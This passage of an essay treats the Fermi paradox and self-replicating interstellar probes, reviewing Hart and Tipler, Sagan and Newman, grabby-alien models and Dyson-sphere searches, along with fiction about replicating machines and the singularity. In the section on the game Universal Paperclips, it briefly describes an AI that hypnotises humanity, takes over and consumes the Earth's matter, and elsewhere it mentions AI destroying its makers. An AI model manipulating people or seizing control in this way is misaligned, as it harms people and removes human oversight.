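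Some critics of the argument hold that nobody is harmed by never existing, so an empty galaxy is no loss to the people who might have lived there. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, examines whether the expected value of the future is positive. If settlement produced more suffering than happiness, a larger population would make things worse.

Others doubt that settling space would make humanity safer. In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile P. Torres uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that it could make annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that Torres's picture of conflict is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. It still accepts that any plan for humanity's long-term future should consider the risk of suffering.

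## What the absence of visible alien machines implies

If self-replicating probes can cross the galaxy in a few million years, another civilization could have sent them long before people existed. Kipping points to Kepler-444, a star with five small planets that is about 11 billion years old, more than twice the age of the Sun. Nobody has seen such probes, which may be evidence about whether expansion between the stars can work.

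### The argument of Hart and Tipler

In 1975 Michael Hart argued that alien civilizations probably don't exist, because they would have had plenty of time to reach Earth and none are here. He called their absence Fact A. In 1980 Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes to the argument. A civilization using them would pay for only the first few, so expense would no longer be a good reason not to explore the galaxy.

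1. A civilisation somewhat more advanced than ours can build self-replicating probes.
2. If such civilisations existed, at least one would launch them.
3. The probes would reach every star within a small part of the galaxy's age. Tipler allowed 300 million years.
4. We would have noticed them, and we haven't.
5. Therefore, no other civilisation in our galaxy has reached that stage.

Anyone who thinks that civilisations are common can instead conclude that the probes don't work, that nobody sends them, or that we have failed to notice them. Fact A is consistent with both a galaxy without builders and one where building fails.

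Tipler had no design to show that the probes would work. In the 1979 version of the argument, quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he assumed that a universal constructor with human-level intelligence "should be developed within a century, according to the experts". On motive, Tipler's later paper *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) assumes that intelligent life inevitably leaves its planet and never stops expanding. Hart argued more modestly that civilisations will differ and that only one has to choose expansion for the argument to hold.

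In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), Freitas, who had designed a self-replicating probe, called it a fallacy to infer that extraterrestrial intelligence doesn't exist because we haven't observed it. The claim that we would have noticed alien machines is weak, because a quiet machine in the asteroid belt would be very hard to find.

Wiley estimates that between 100 and 100 billion alien probes should be in the solar system now. The lower figure assumes that 100,000 societies have existed in the galaxy, that a tenth of them launched one replicating mission each, and that each mission reached 1% of the stars. Wiley takes the number of societies from other people's guesses. If ours is the only society, the estimate falls to zero, so the calculation only restates the puzzle for people who already believe that the galaxy has had many societies.

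### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 by following the consequences of exponential growth further than he had. According to Bertolami (2010), in *Cosmological thinking*, they found that probes replicating unchecked would turn the whole galaxy into machines in about 2 million years. They concluded that no sensible civilisation would build anything so dangerous.

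Their figure comes from counting doublings. The galaxy's stars weigh roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms and Freitas's ship about 10¹⁰, so a population that began with one such ship would have to double 103 times. Over 2 million years, each doubling could take 19,000 years. But this calculation works only if every new machine has fresh material beside it, and in fact machines would have to travel to find some. If each generation took 19,000 years and moved 10 light-years further out, the probes would need about 190 million years to cross the galaxy. Stars are also hard to dismantle, because pulling the Sun apart against its gravity would take all the energy it emits in roughly 30 million years.

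The 2-million-year figure is therefore far too low. The worry remains, though, because even 190 million years is only about 2% of the galaxy's age.

Prudence is a weaker explanation than it looks, because every civilisation able to build the machines would have to hold back. If each independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them held back would be 90% for ten civilisations but only 0.004% for a thousand. Kipping reports that critics call this kind of explanation the "monocultural fallacy". Prudence could still explain the absence if there were very few builders, which is nearly what Tipler concluded, or if something led them all to the same decision. An obvious danger might do that, but a civilisation that learned of the danger from an accident would already have released the machines.

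#### How likely is a runaway probe?

Tipler accepted that probes might mutate or escape control, but argued that engineers could build in checks so that a copy with a corrupted program would never start working. Wiley supports this by comparing runaway probes to cancer. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of copies needed to put one probe at every star in the galaxy. If probes copied themselves as safely as cells do, the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

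The argument depends mostly on that "if". Cells evolved their repair systems over billions of years, and nobody has built a factory that copies itself even once from raw rock. Failure could also do more harm in probes than in cells, because a tumour harms one body, while a single runaway probe could in principle consume everything within reach.

Ellery proposes a limit on the number of generations, modelled on the caps on human chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each copy would lose one memory cell from a blank tail, and once the tail was gone, further copying would destroy working instructions. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) puts the number of generations needed to fill the galaxy at 24, so the tail could be short. But a machine whose counter failed would keep multiplying after the others had stopped, much as cancer cells do when they get round their own limit.

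Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down replicators. Others have imagined mutant probes that prey on normal ones. Neither would easily clear the galaxy of replicators. Nicholson and Forgan note that a mutant would have the same top speed as its prey, and Wiley adds that it would have to stop and copy itself just as often.

### Errors, missing parts and bad luck

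Probes may set out and then fail. Kowald proposes that small manufacturing errors build up from one generation to the next, even if the stored blueprint stays perfect. For example, a slightly inaccurate lathe makes parts for the next lathe, which is then slightly worse.

In Kowald's model, a probe's working condition after n generations is

S = qⁿ

where q is the share of function that each copy keeps. The time needed to build the next copy is k/(S − 0.1), so copying slows as S falls and stops when S reaches 10%. With q at 0.95, a first copying time of 500 years and stars 5 light-years apart, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They never get past 225 light-years.

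Kowald calls this a toy model, and the 5% loss is only an illustration. The table applies the same formula to smaller losses and longer flights.

| Function lost per copy | Generations before copying stops | Reach with 5-light-year hops | Reach with 100-light-year hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light-years | 4,500 light-years |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 | 230,000 |
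| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 | 2.3 million |

With a loss of 0.1% per copy, long-range probes could still cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years. Copying errors would hardly matter in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan because it needs only two or three generations of probes.

Error correction could remove the limit. Ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins, also make the proteins for new ribosomes, so their mistakes could compound. Biologists found that this happens only below a critical accuracy. Living cells normally operate above it, where the error rate settles at a steady level. A factory could do the same by measuring each part against the blueprint and scrapping bad ones. Kowald agrees that this is possible but thinks no builders would do it, because checking slows down copying and short-lived builders care mainly about nearby stars. The explanation would fail if even one builder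 used error correction, just as Sagan and Newman's would fail if even one was not prudent.

In *What the Comments Taught Me*, the metallurgist Marinko (2026) raises a more practical objection, incomplete closure. However accurate its machines are, a line of probes ends when it runs out of the parts it can't make. Marinko argues that living things avoid this only because they tolerate huge errors, lose most of their offspring and have had billions of years, while a probe has to meet exact specifications on schedule. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build such a probe soon, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could in ten billion years.

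In *Fermi and Lotka*, Peacock (2018) tries to explain the limit with survival statistics. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the share of scientists who publish n papers is about 0.6/n², so very few publish many. Peacock suggests that the share of species that survive n threats to their existence follows a similar law, and that probes would face the same odds.

The law eliminates species too slowly to empty a galaxy. Starting with 10 billion species, the formula would leave 600,000 after 100 threats, and it would take about 77,000 threats to reduce the number to one. Peacock doesn't estimate how many threats there are, and the evidence for the law comes from golf tournaments, citations and air combat. Unlike a species on a single planet, probes would also be spread over many stars, so those that survived a disaster could replace the ones it destroyed.

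### Civilisations that expand too fast to see

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, take it as given that civilisations can expand through space and ask where the expanding civilisations would be. In their three-parameter model, "grabby" civilisations spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

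- **How the chance of a new civilisation rises with time.** If life must pass through n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the history of the Earth. On average, n hard steps divide the time available into n + 1 equal parts. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. They use six.
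- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** They assume that the present date is a typical one for such a civilisation to begin, whether or not humanity ever becomes one.
- **How fast they expand.** They infer this from the fact that we don't see any.

The third estimate depends on a selection effect. Suppose a civilisation begins expanding a billion light-years away. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, the first light from that expansion reaches us after a billion years. If the civilisation's frontier moves at a tenth of light speed, we could then watch it approach for nine billion years. At 90% of light speed we would have about 110 million years, and at 99% about ten million. Once the frontier arrives, no observers like us can arise here. Hanson and colleagues find that if the frontier's speed is within about 25% of light speed, observers like us are more likely to see an empty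 sky than a partly filled one.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The paper uses the empty sky to set the speed at which these civilisations expand, so the empty sky can't count as evidence for or against the model. Nobody has independent evidence that machines can spread at three quarters of the speed of light.

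#### Are we really early?

The main reason to believe the model is that it explains why we exist so early. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so if the chance of intelligent life rises as a high power of time, almost all of it should appear around such stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no habitable planet lasts longer than 50 billion years. In the model, intelligent life appears early because it has to arise before grabby civilisations take over the universe.

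Critics doubt that there is a puzzle. Kipping notes that Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps idea in 2025, proposing that the steps may not have been unlikely and that complex life had to wait for suitable conditions on the Earth's surface, such as enough oxygen. In that case, the dates of events in the Earth's history are weak evidence of how much luck was involved, and the high power of time loses its support. We would also be less early if planets of small stars were mostly uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out those planets assumes intelligent life can arise only in much the way it did here.

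Kipping's own model leaves out hard steps. If civilisations could launch from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and their machines spread at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one launch per billion galaxies would be enough. Our existence in an unfilled region therefore seems to severely limit how often civilisations launch such machines, unless the machines leave no room for new observers. In that case, people could only ever find themselves in an unfilled region, so our existence is weak evidence about the rest of the universe.

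Kipping also tries a rule that favours universes with more observers. Under this rule, the most likely share of space filled is about 63%, because too few launches would imply few civilisations and too many would leave no space for them. Philosophers disagree about whether to use the rule.

### What searches have found

Telescopes provide more direct evidence. A Dyson swarm would emit waste heat mostly at infrared wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres, much as dust around young stars and red giants does. According to Ellery, searches with the infrared satellites IRAS and ISO found no swarms.

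The largest search of whole galaxies used the WISE satellite. The website Centauri Dreams reports that Jason Wright's group looked at tens of thousands of galaxies and found no sign of machines capturing their starlight. In the group's 2015 results, no galaxy turned more than 85% of its starlight into infrared heat, and only 50 could have been turning more than half. Completely enclosed galaxies must therefore be very rare, but the results don't exclude galaxies where machines use a tenth of the light.

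Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searched 5 million individual stars within about 1,000 light-years for signs of Dyson spheres. In 2024 it reported seven small, dim stars with more infrared light than expected. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to three of them, known as A, B and G. The source near G looked like a distant galaxy with an active black hole. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) discusses whether dusty galaxies behind the stars could explain the extra infrared light in all seven cases.

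*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) tested whether the infrared glow is centred on the star for nine candidates, including later additions. It found clear evidence of contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for H and J. D, E, F and I still have no obvious natural explanation. Separating a star from a galaxy behind it requires much sharper infrared images, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, have observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. Even if all four unexplained candidates were swarms, they would account for less than one in a million of the stars searched. Swarms could also have existed and disappeared, since without maintenance a swarm would soon grind itself to dust.

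#### Looking closer to home

Searches for alien probes have covered very little of the solar system. In the early 1980s Freitas searched the Lagrange points, where an object can keep a steady position relative to the Earth and the Moon, and found nothing. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, and the bright spots it photographed on Ceres are most likely ice and salt. Researchers have also trained AI models to find human-made debris in images of the Moon, and Centauri Dreams (2026) suggests that the same method might detect older, alien artifacts.

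Ellery proposes looking for chemical traces of nuclear reactors that a probe might have built from local material if it used the Moon as a factory site. Splitting atoms produces isotopes such as neodymium-144 and barium-137, so the ratio of thorium to these isotopes would be unusual near an old reactor. Ellery also suggests that visitors might have buried a gift, such as a universal constructor, among metal deposits that only a technically advanced species would dig up.

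The isotope test would add little to the cost of lunar prospecting, and a positive result would be very important. A negative result would mean little, because a probe could have used another power source, settled on another body or never come. The idea of a buried gift depends on a guess about how aliens would behave.

### How far the silence should move an estimate

The absence of visible alien machines is evidence against the possibility of replicating interstellar probes, to the extent that we would expect to see such probes if they were possible. Sagan's best-known answer to Tipler, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore too strong. If such probes are impossible, we are certain to see none. If they are possible, let a be the probability that we would still see none, because nobody else became able to build them, those who could chose not to send them, or we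 missed them. Seeing none therefore multiplies the odds that such probes are possible by a.

| Chance of silence if probes are possible (a) | Belief that they are possible, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

The bottom rows suit someone who is sure that the galaxy has produced many civilisations, but nobody has good grounds for that certainty, since we know of only one planet with life. For anyone who gives at least a one-in-three chance to humanity being the first in the galaxy, the absence of visible alien machines should reduce the odds by at most a factor of three. A modest reduction is reasonable, and engineering problems such as closure deserve more weight.

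The absence of visible alien machines is also evidence about only the last steps of the forecast. Nobody could see an automated economy doubling every year on a planet orbiting another star, or a factory copying itself on that planet's moon. Infrared surveys would detect alien industry only if it captured a large share of a star's light, so their results provide no evidence about whether people could automate industry on Earth.

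The absence of visible alien machines also doesn't show that AI destroys its makers, an explanation that Ellery mentions. An AI that had replaced a civilisation could build probes itself, so its makers' extinction wouldn't explain why we see none.

Discovering that life began separately on Mars could make the absence of visible alien machines much more informative. Life would then probably be common, and it would be harder to explain the absence by saying that life rarely begins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that such a find would be bad news for humanity, because whatever stops life from expanding into space would then be more likely to lie ahead of us. Peacock disagrees and would welcome signs of complex life as evidence that it can survive many dangers. Before drawing either conclusion, scientists would have to show that the life on Mars was unrelated to ours, because meteorites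 have carried rock between the two planets.

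## How fiction has portrayed self-replicating machines and the singularity

Novelists described machines that reproduce, cross space and wipe out other life well before Tipler and Freitas argued about alien probes. A novelist may specify how fast such a machine copies itself, where it gets parts and energy, and why it keeps going. Readers can compare those choices with the calculations, though a story can't show that the machine would work.

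### Machines that keep producing

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a remote country that banned most machinery after a treatise convinced its people that machines evolve much faster than animals and would end up ruling them. The treatise argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need human help to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees. It also argues that a machine doesn't have to make its own kind, and compares a complicated machine to a city, with each part coming from a different line of makers. Input-output tables describe industry in much the same way.

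Butler's machines lack full closure because people do part of the work of reproduction, so people can stop them. The Erewhonians destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. Mountains cut Erewhon off from any rival that might have kept its machines. Binder doubts that a ban could last on the real Earth, where no country is so isolated.

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", which *Galaxy* magazine published in November 1955, automated underground factories still deliver food and consumer goods five years after a world war, using up the raw materials that survivors need to rebuild. When some of the survivors destroy a delivery, the truck radios for an identical one. They then write on a complaint form that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", hoping that a meaningless word will force the factory to talk to them. It sends a robot that can speak but can't follow their argument for shutting the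 factory down. The survivors finally trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce tungsten. In the ruins they find a hidden level still working, shooting out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories.

*One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) suggests that von Neumann's theory may have influenced Dick. The dates allow this but give it little support, because Dick's agent received the manuscript in October 1954, six months before *Scientific American* explained the theory to a wide readership. Dick later gave a simpler origin for the story, the thought that fully automated factories might develop a survival instinct, as living things have.

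The fight over tungsten makes sense as engineering. NASA's 1980 team also found that a factory's scarcest element determines how much ground it must dig. The seeds are much less plausible, since the same team estimated that starting a factory would take about 100 tonnes of equipment and couldn't show that even this would be enough.

Dick's factories also avoid the objection that production is limited by demand, because they follow an old instruction and don't need a buyer. Frederik Pohl had treated that objection as comedy a year earlier in "The Midas Plague", in which robots produce so much that the law makes poor people consume a quota. One man has his own robots wear out his clothes and furniture for him, and the government adopts the idea. Korinek's economy has a similar solution, with machines absorbing the output of other machines.

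### Machines that evolve and machines that kill

In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship lands on a desert planet to find out why the crew of an earlier ship died. Its scientists conclude that alien machines were stranded there millions of years ago and competed for energy and metal. The large, clever ones lost to tiny metal "flies" that live on sunlight and gather in clouds when threatened. A cloud produces magnetic fields strong enough to erase human memories and disable computers. The flies have no plan, and no individual fly is intelligent. The ship's navigator decides that people should leave the planet alone.

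Lem was right that being small is an advantage, since tiny machines collect more sunlight for their mass, just as Osmanov's microscopic probes collect more gas for theirs. Lem says far less about how an insect-sized machine would refine the metal to build copies of itself.

To evolve, Lem's flies also need copying errors that are sometimes useful, and a planet harsh enough to remove the failures. However, errors in the constructor's plan usually leave the offspring of von Neumann's machine sterile, and errors in Kowald's probes only do harm. The flies would at least have had time to evolve, since at one generation a year, a few million years would contain more than ten times as many generations as separate people from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

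Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in 1963, are enormous automated warships left over from a war between two extinct species. Their orders are to destroy all life, so they are dangerous without having to evolve. One of Saberhagen's characters points out that a single warship is not a von Neumann machine because it can't build another, but that the whole system, including its automated shipyards, is. Like Butler, Saberhagen therefore treats replication as something done by an industry. His ships travel faster than light, so they avoid the long journeys that limit real probes.

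Researchers borrowed both the idea and the name. In 1983 the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin included deadly probes in a review of explanations for why we see no aliens, and later writers call this the Berserker hypothesis. Its simplest form, in which the probes attack all life, has a serious problem, because they should have reached Earth long before there were people. Oxygen has marked the Earth as a living planet for more than two billion years, and probes making ten-light-year hops could cross the galaxy in about six million years.

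The hypothesis is easier to reconcile with our survival if the machines attack only technology, such as radio transmitters. A listening post ten light-years away would receive a broadcast after ten years, and a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another hundred to get here. The total of about 110 years is roughly the age of our first strong broadcasts, so our survival so far is only weak evidence against machines of this sort.

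### Explorers and heirs

Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) portrays self-replicating machines whose makers value minds and cultivate them where they can. One machine, a black slab two kilometres long, multiplies inside Jupiter until the copies have compressed the planet into a small star. The star's light melts the ice of the moon Europa, where simple life has been developing in the dark.

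The timetable is harder to accept. With the proportions Clarke gives and the density of water, the slab would weigh about 400 million tonnes, and its copies would have to double about 52 times to match Jupiter's mass. The crew is warned to leave within fifteen days, which allows about seven hours for each doubling. Suppose building each kilogram released 100 megajoules of heat, Freitas's figure for microscopic replicators. Even before it became a star, Jupiter would then give off about 10,000 times as much heat as the Sun during the last doubling.

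Dennis E. Taylor's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)* (2016), the first of his Bobiverse novels, gives a self-replicating probe a human mind. Bob Johansson, a software engineer, dies in an accident and wakes in the next century as a program that a religious government plans to use to pilot a von Neumann probe. After escaping a war on Earth, he mines asteroids and builds more ships, each with a copy of himself on board. The copies differ in temperament from the start, and some refuse the jobs he planned for them.

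Taylor pays more attention to manufacturing than most novelists do. The number of printers limits production, so Bob must repeatedly choose between printing other things he needs and printing another printer, much as Freitas's seed takes 500 years to enlarge its factory before it builds a ship. But Taylor's printers place individual atoms, which solves closure in one step, and Bob needs only about a year to make his first copies. His ships also accelerate without expelling propellant, so the rocket equation doesn't apply. With ten-light-year hops, the frontier would advance at 87% of light speed if ships travelled at 95% of light speed and building took a year after each hop, compared with 1.7% for Freitas's 500 years of building and ships at a tenth of light speed.

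Taylor later gives the Bobs faster-than-light radio. Without it, a Bob who asked a colleague ten light-years away for advice would wait twenty years for the answer.

#### *Universal Paperclips*

In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player expands paperclip production from a single factory to interstellar probes. The game is based on Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. At first the player sets prices, buys wire and makes clips one at a time. Growth is limited by customer demand, which the player can raise by lowering the price or paying for marketing. Then the AI hypnotises humanity and takes over, and demand disappears from the game because the AI makes clips for their own sake. Drones harvest the Earth's matter, solar farms power the factories, and the player designs self-replicating probes by dividing a fixed number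 of points among abilities such as speed, replication and protection from hazards. Some probes drift from their purpose and become enemies.

The game models an owner whose aims no amount of industry would satisfy. It also shows how easily people underestimate repeated doubling. The Earth supplies about 6 × 10²⁷ clips and the universe about 3 × 10⁵⁵, but it takes only 92 doublings to get from the first number to the second, and a player can finish in an afternoon. Because the game tracks the percentage of the universe explored and leaves out distance, growth can stay exponential almost to the end, long after real probes would have run short of nearby stars.

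### Writing about minds greater than ours

Vernor Vinge encountered the singularity as a problem in writing fiction before he developed a theory of it. He recalled that the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected his proposal for a story about a man with superhuman intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge used the word "singularity" for this limit in a 1983 magazine column and in fiction before his 1993 essay, which described writers of technically careful science fiction running into a wall across the future.

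Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) never shows the singularity directly. About 300 people who were inside spheres where time stops in the twenty-third century come out to find the Earth empty. Fifty million years later, they are still arguing about whether humanity became something greater or aliens killed everyone. Meanwhile, a detective investigates the murder of a woman whom somebody shut out of the spheres to live out her life alone. The last to leave before humanity disappeared have the best equipment, and even a few years' difference matters, so Vinge can still show progress speeding up.

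In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vernor Vinge limits intelligence with invented physics. The galaxy is divided into zones, with faster travel and greater intelligence possible farther from the centre. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing can travel faster than light or become superhumanly intelligent. Godlike minds live at the galaxy's edge, and human adventures are possible in the region between. When explorers wake an ancient hostile intelligence, it spreads mainly by taking over existing computers and minds, so it doesn't have to wait for self-replicating factories. There is no evidence for the zones, and Vinge never offered them as a forecast. He used them to write about a world in which a singularity has happened somewhere else.

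#### *Accelerando*

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows three generations of one family through the singularity. In the first episode, uploaded lobsters look for somewhere to live and end up as crew for a self-replicating space project (Glenn, 2022, *HADRON AGE SF (42)*). Short bulletins then describe how the solar system changes from decade to decade. Computing power per kilogram follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off instead of rising to infinity.

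By the 2050s, energy brokers have broken up Mercury, and "a million billion" fist-sized computers orbit the Sun. This would be a sparse Dyson swarm. If each computer were ten centimetres across, together they would cover about the area of Australia. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, they would intercept some 70 petawatts, more than 3,000 times present human energy use, but they would contain only about one part in 200 million of Mercury's mass. There is no explanation in the bulletins of what happened to the rest.

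Stross accounts for waste heat by making the backs of his computers glow dull red. At Mercury's distance from the Sun they would be about 630 kelvin, a little too cool to glow visibly, so the red ones would have to orbit closer. He also writes, in a fictional bulletin, that lifting Jupiter's mass would take centuries even with all the Sun's energy, which agrees with Dyson's figure of 800 years. But his inner planets are dismantled within decades, far faster than their surfaces could shed the waste heat.

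Stross's most carefully worked-out replicators are the balloon cities in Saturn's atmosphere. Each takes months to grow, several hundred exist, and the builders expect to cover the planet within a couple of decades. If a city is five kilometres across, that requires about 23 more doublings, or one every ten months, which is consistent with the stated growth time. Stross also notes that growth will slow towards the end because metals are scarce in the planet's depths and hard to extract from there.

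The family's starship weighs about a kilogram and carries its crew as software. Lasers at home push its sail to a fraction of light speed. To slow down, it releases part of the sail as a mirror, which reflects the beam back at the ship. Using the lasers for both avoids the enormous fuel load of Freitas's probe. At a tenth of light speed, a kilogram has as much kinetic energy as a large power station produces in five days. But the ship depends on the lasers staying on, and it is stranded three light-years from home when they shut down without warning.

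*Accelerando* also offers an explanation for the absence of aliens. Its greatest minds live in "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of computers around a star, and don't travel because they would fall too far behind on the news. The physics is sound. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a signal would seem to take 57 years to cross a brain half a light-hour wide, and a message to the nearest star and its reply would seem to take more than eight million years. Like prudence, however, this explains the absence of aliens only if every civilisation behaves the same way, since a slower machine that didn't need the news could still leave.

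Stross never describes the new minds from the inside. The people who can't follow the machines' economy without rebuilding their brains move to Saturn, and he tells the story from there. Newcomers learn from a leaflet that their new society is the richest they have ever heard of, but that its neighbours consider it a poor backwater.

### What research and industry took from fiction

Fiction and research have influenced each other. Dyson credited the idea for his shell of collectors to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), which describes stars surrounded by light traps. I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The novelist Stephen Baxter wrote the study of AI-run spacecraft with Andreas Hein. Brin's story "Lungfish" imagines probes from different species competing like animals. Danaylov (2011) says in *Charlie Stross* that *Accelerando* was part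 of the reason for starting a blog and podcast about the singularity.

Stross himself does not believe in the singularity. He told the news agency AFP that he wrote the book while trying to bottle up the "future shock" he felt as an overworked programmer at an internet start-up. In a 2011 essay, quoted that year in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity*, he expected neither a fast nor a slow take-off, only machines that become more responsive to people's needs. The economist Robin Hanson's *Stross on Singularity* quotes him conceding that he couldn't prove this.

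In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam, another novelist, also expected no singularity soon, partly because companies had little incentive to work on strong AI. That reason no longer holds, since the largest AI companies now compete to build it. His other argument, that even a strong AI would be unlikely to improve itself very suddenly, is still disputed.

Stross now worries about readers who took the stories as plans. In an article quoted in *The Crazy Years*, he connects Elon Musk's wish to settle Mars and Jeff Bezos's interest in giant orbital habitats to the science fiction they grew up with. Some direct evidence supports this, since SpaceX named the ships its rockets land on after starships in Iain M. Banks's novels. But the idea for Bezos's habitats comes from the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who published engineering studies of them in the 1970s, and the idea of von Neumann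 probes comes from mathematics. Because fiction and this technical work share a vocabulary, using it doesn't show which source persuaded someone.

Elon Musk has used this vocabulary publicly. According to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026), he said in February 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be the first von Neumann machine. A robot that assembled copies of itself from finished parts would reach only phase A of the 1980 team's four stages. Fraga (2026), in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia*, reports that in October Musk said Google's co-founder Larry Page might be right about exploring the galaxy with self-replicating probes by 2100. Even at the speed of light, probes that left today could reach only the nearest 4,000 or so of the galaxy's more than 100 billion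 stars by then, so they could only begin to explore it.

### The singularity as a religious story

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. Stross and Cory Doctorow used a version of the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of that book, one participant wanted a singularity version of "The Preacher and the Slave", an old labour song that mocks preachers for offering hungry workers "pie in the sky" after death.

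Believers in the singularity expect a sudden transformation of the world, minds with godlike powers and an escape from death by uploading, all of which have parallels in religion. An article in The Space Review describes "pseudo-religious foundations" in enthusiasm for both the singularity and space settlement, and suggests that people in both camps may focus on what they wish would happen. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, argues that the idea of the singularity takes exponential growth to its logical conclusion, and that its boldness leads people to set aside their disbelief.

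*Accelerando* makes the religious element explicit with a Tiplerite church that wants to simulate every possible human being so that all of them can be saved. The church is a joke about Frank Tipler, who argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that computers at the end of the universe will resurrect the dead.

None of this shows whether machines will improve themselves. People told stories about voyages to the Moon from at least the second century, and the stories did not affect whether a rocket could get there. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors argued that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning it rests on faith instead of reasons. A commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross* replied that if they had reasons to think the singularity improbable, they should give them.

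Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, prefers to put a probability on each premise. For the first premise, about AI, he considers anything from 10% to 90% reasonable, and thinks that justifying an estimate as low as 1% would require an insight into human thought that nobody has. If the same range applied to all three of Chalmers's premises, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%, which is too wide a range to justify either putting faith in the conclusion or mocking it.

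The religious comparison can still be used to devise tests. If wishful thinking drove the forecasts, people might tend to predict that the singularity would arrive just in time to save them from death. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in 2012 against a collection of predictions about human-level AI and found no such pattern. However, forecasters often chose dates 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.
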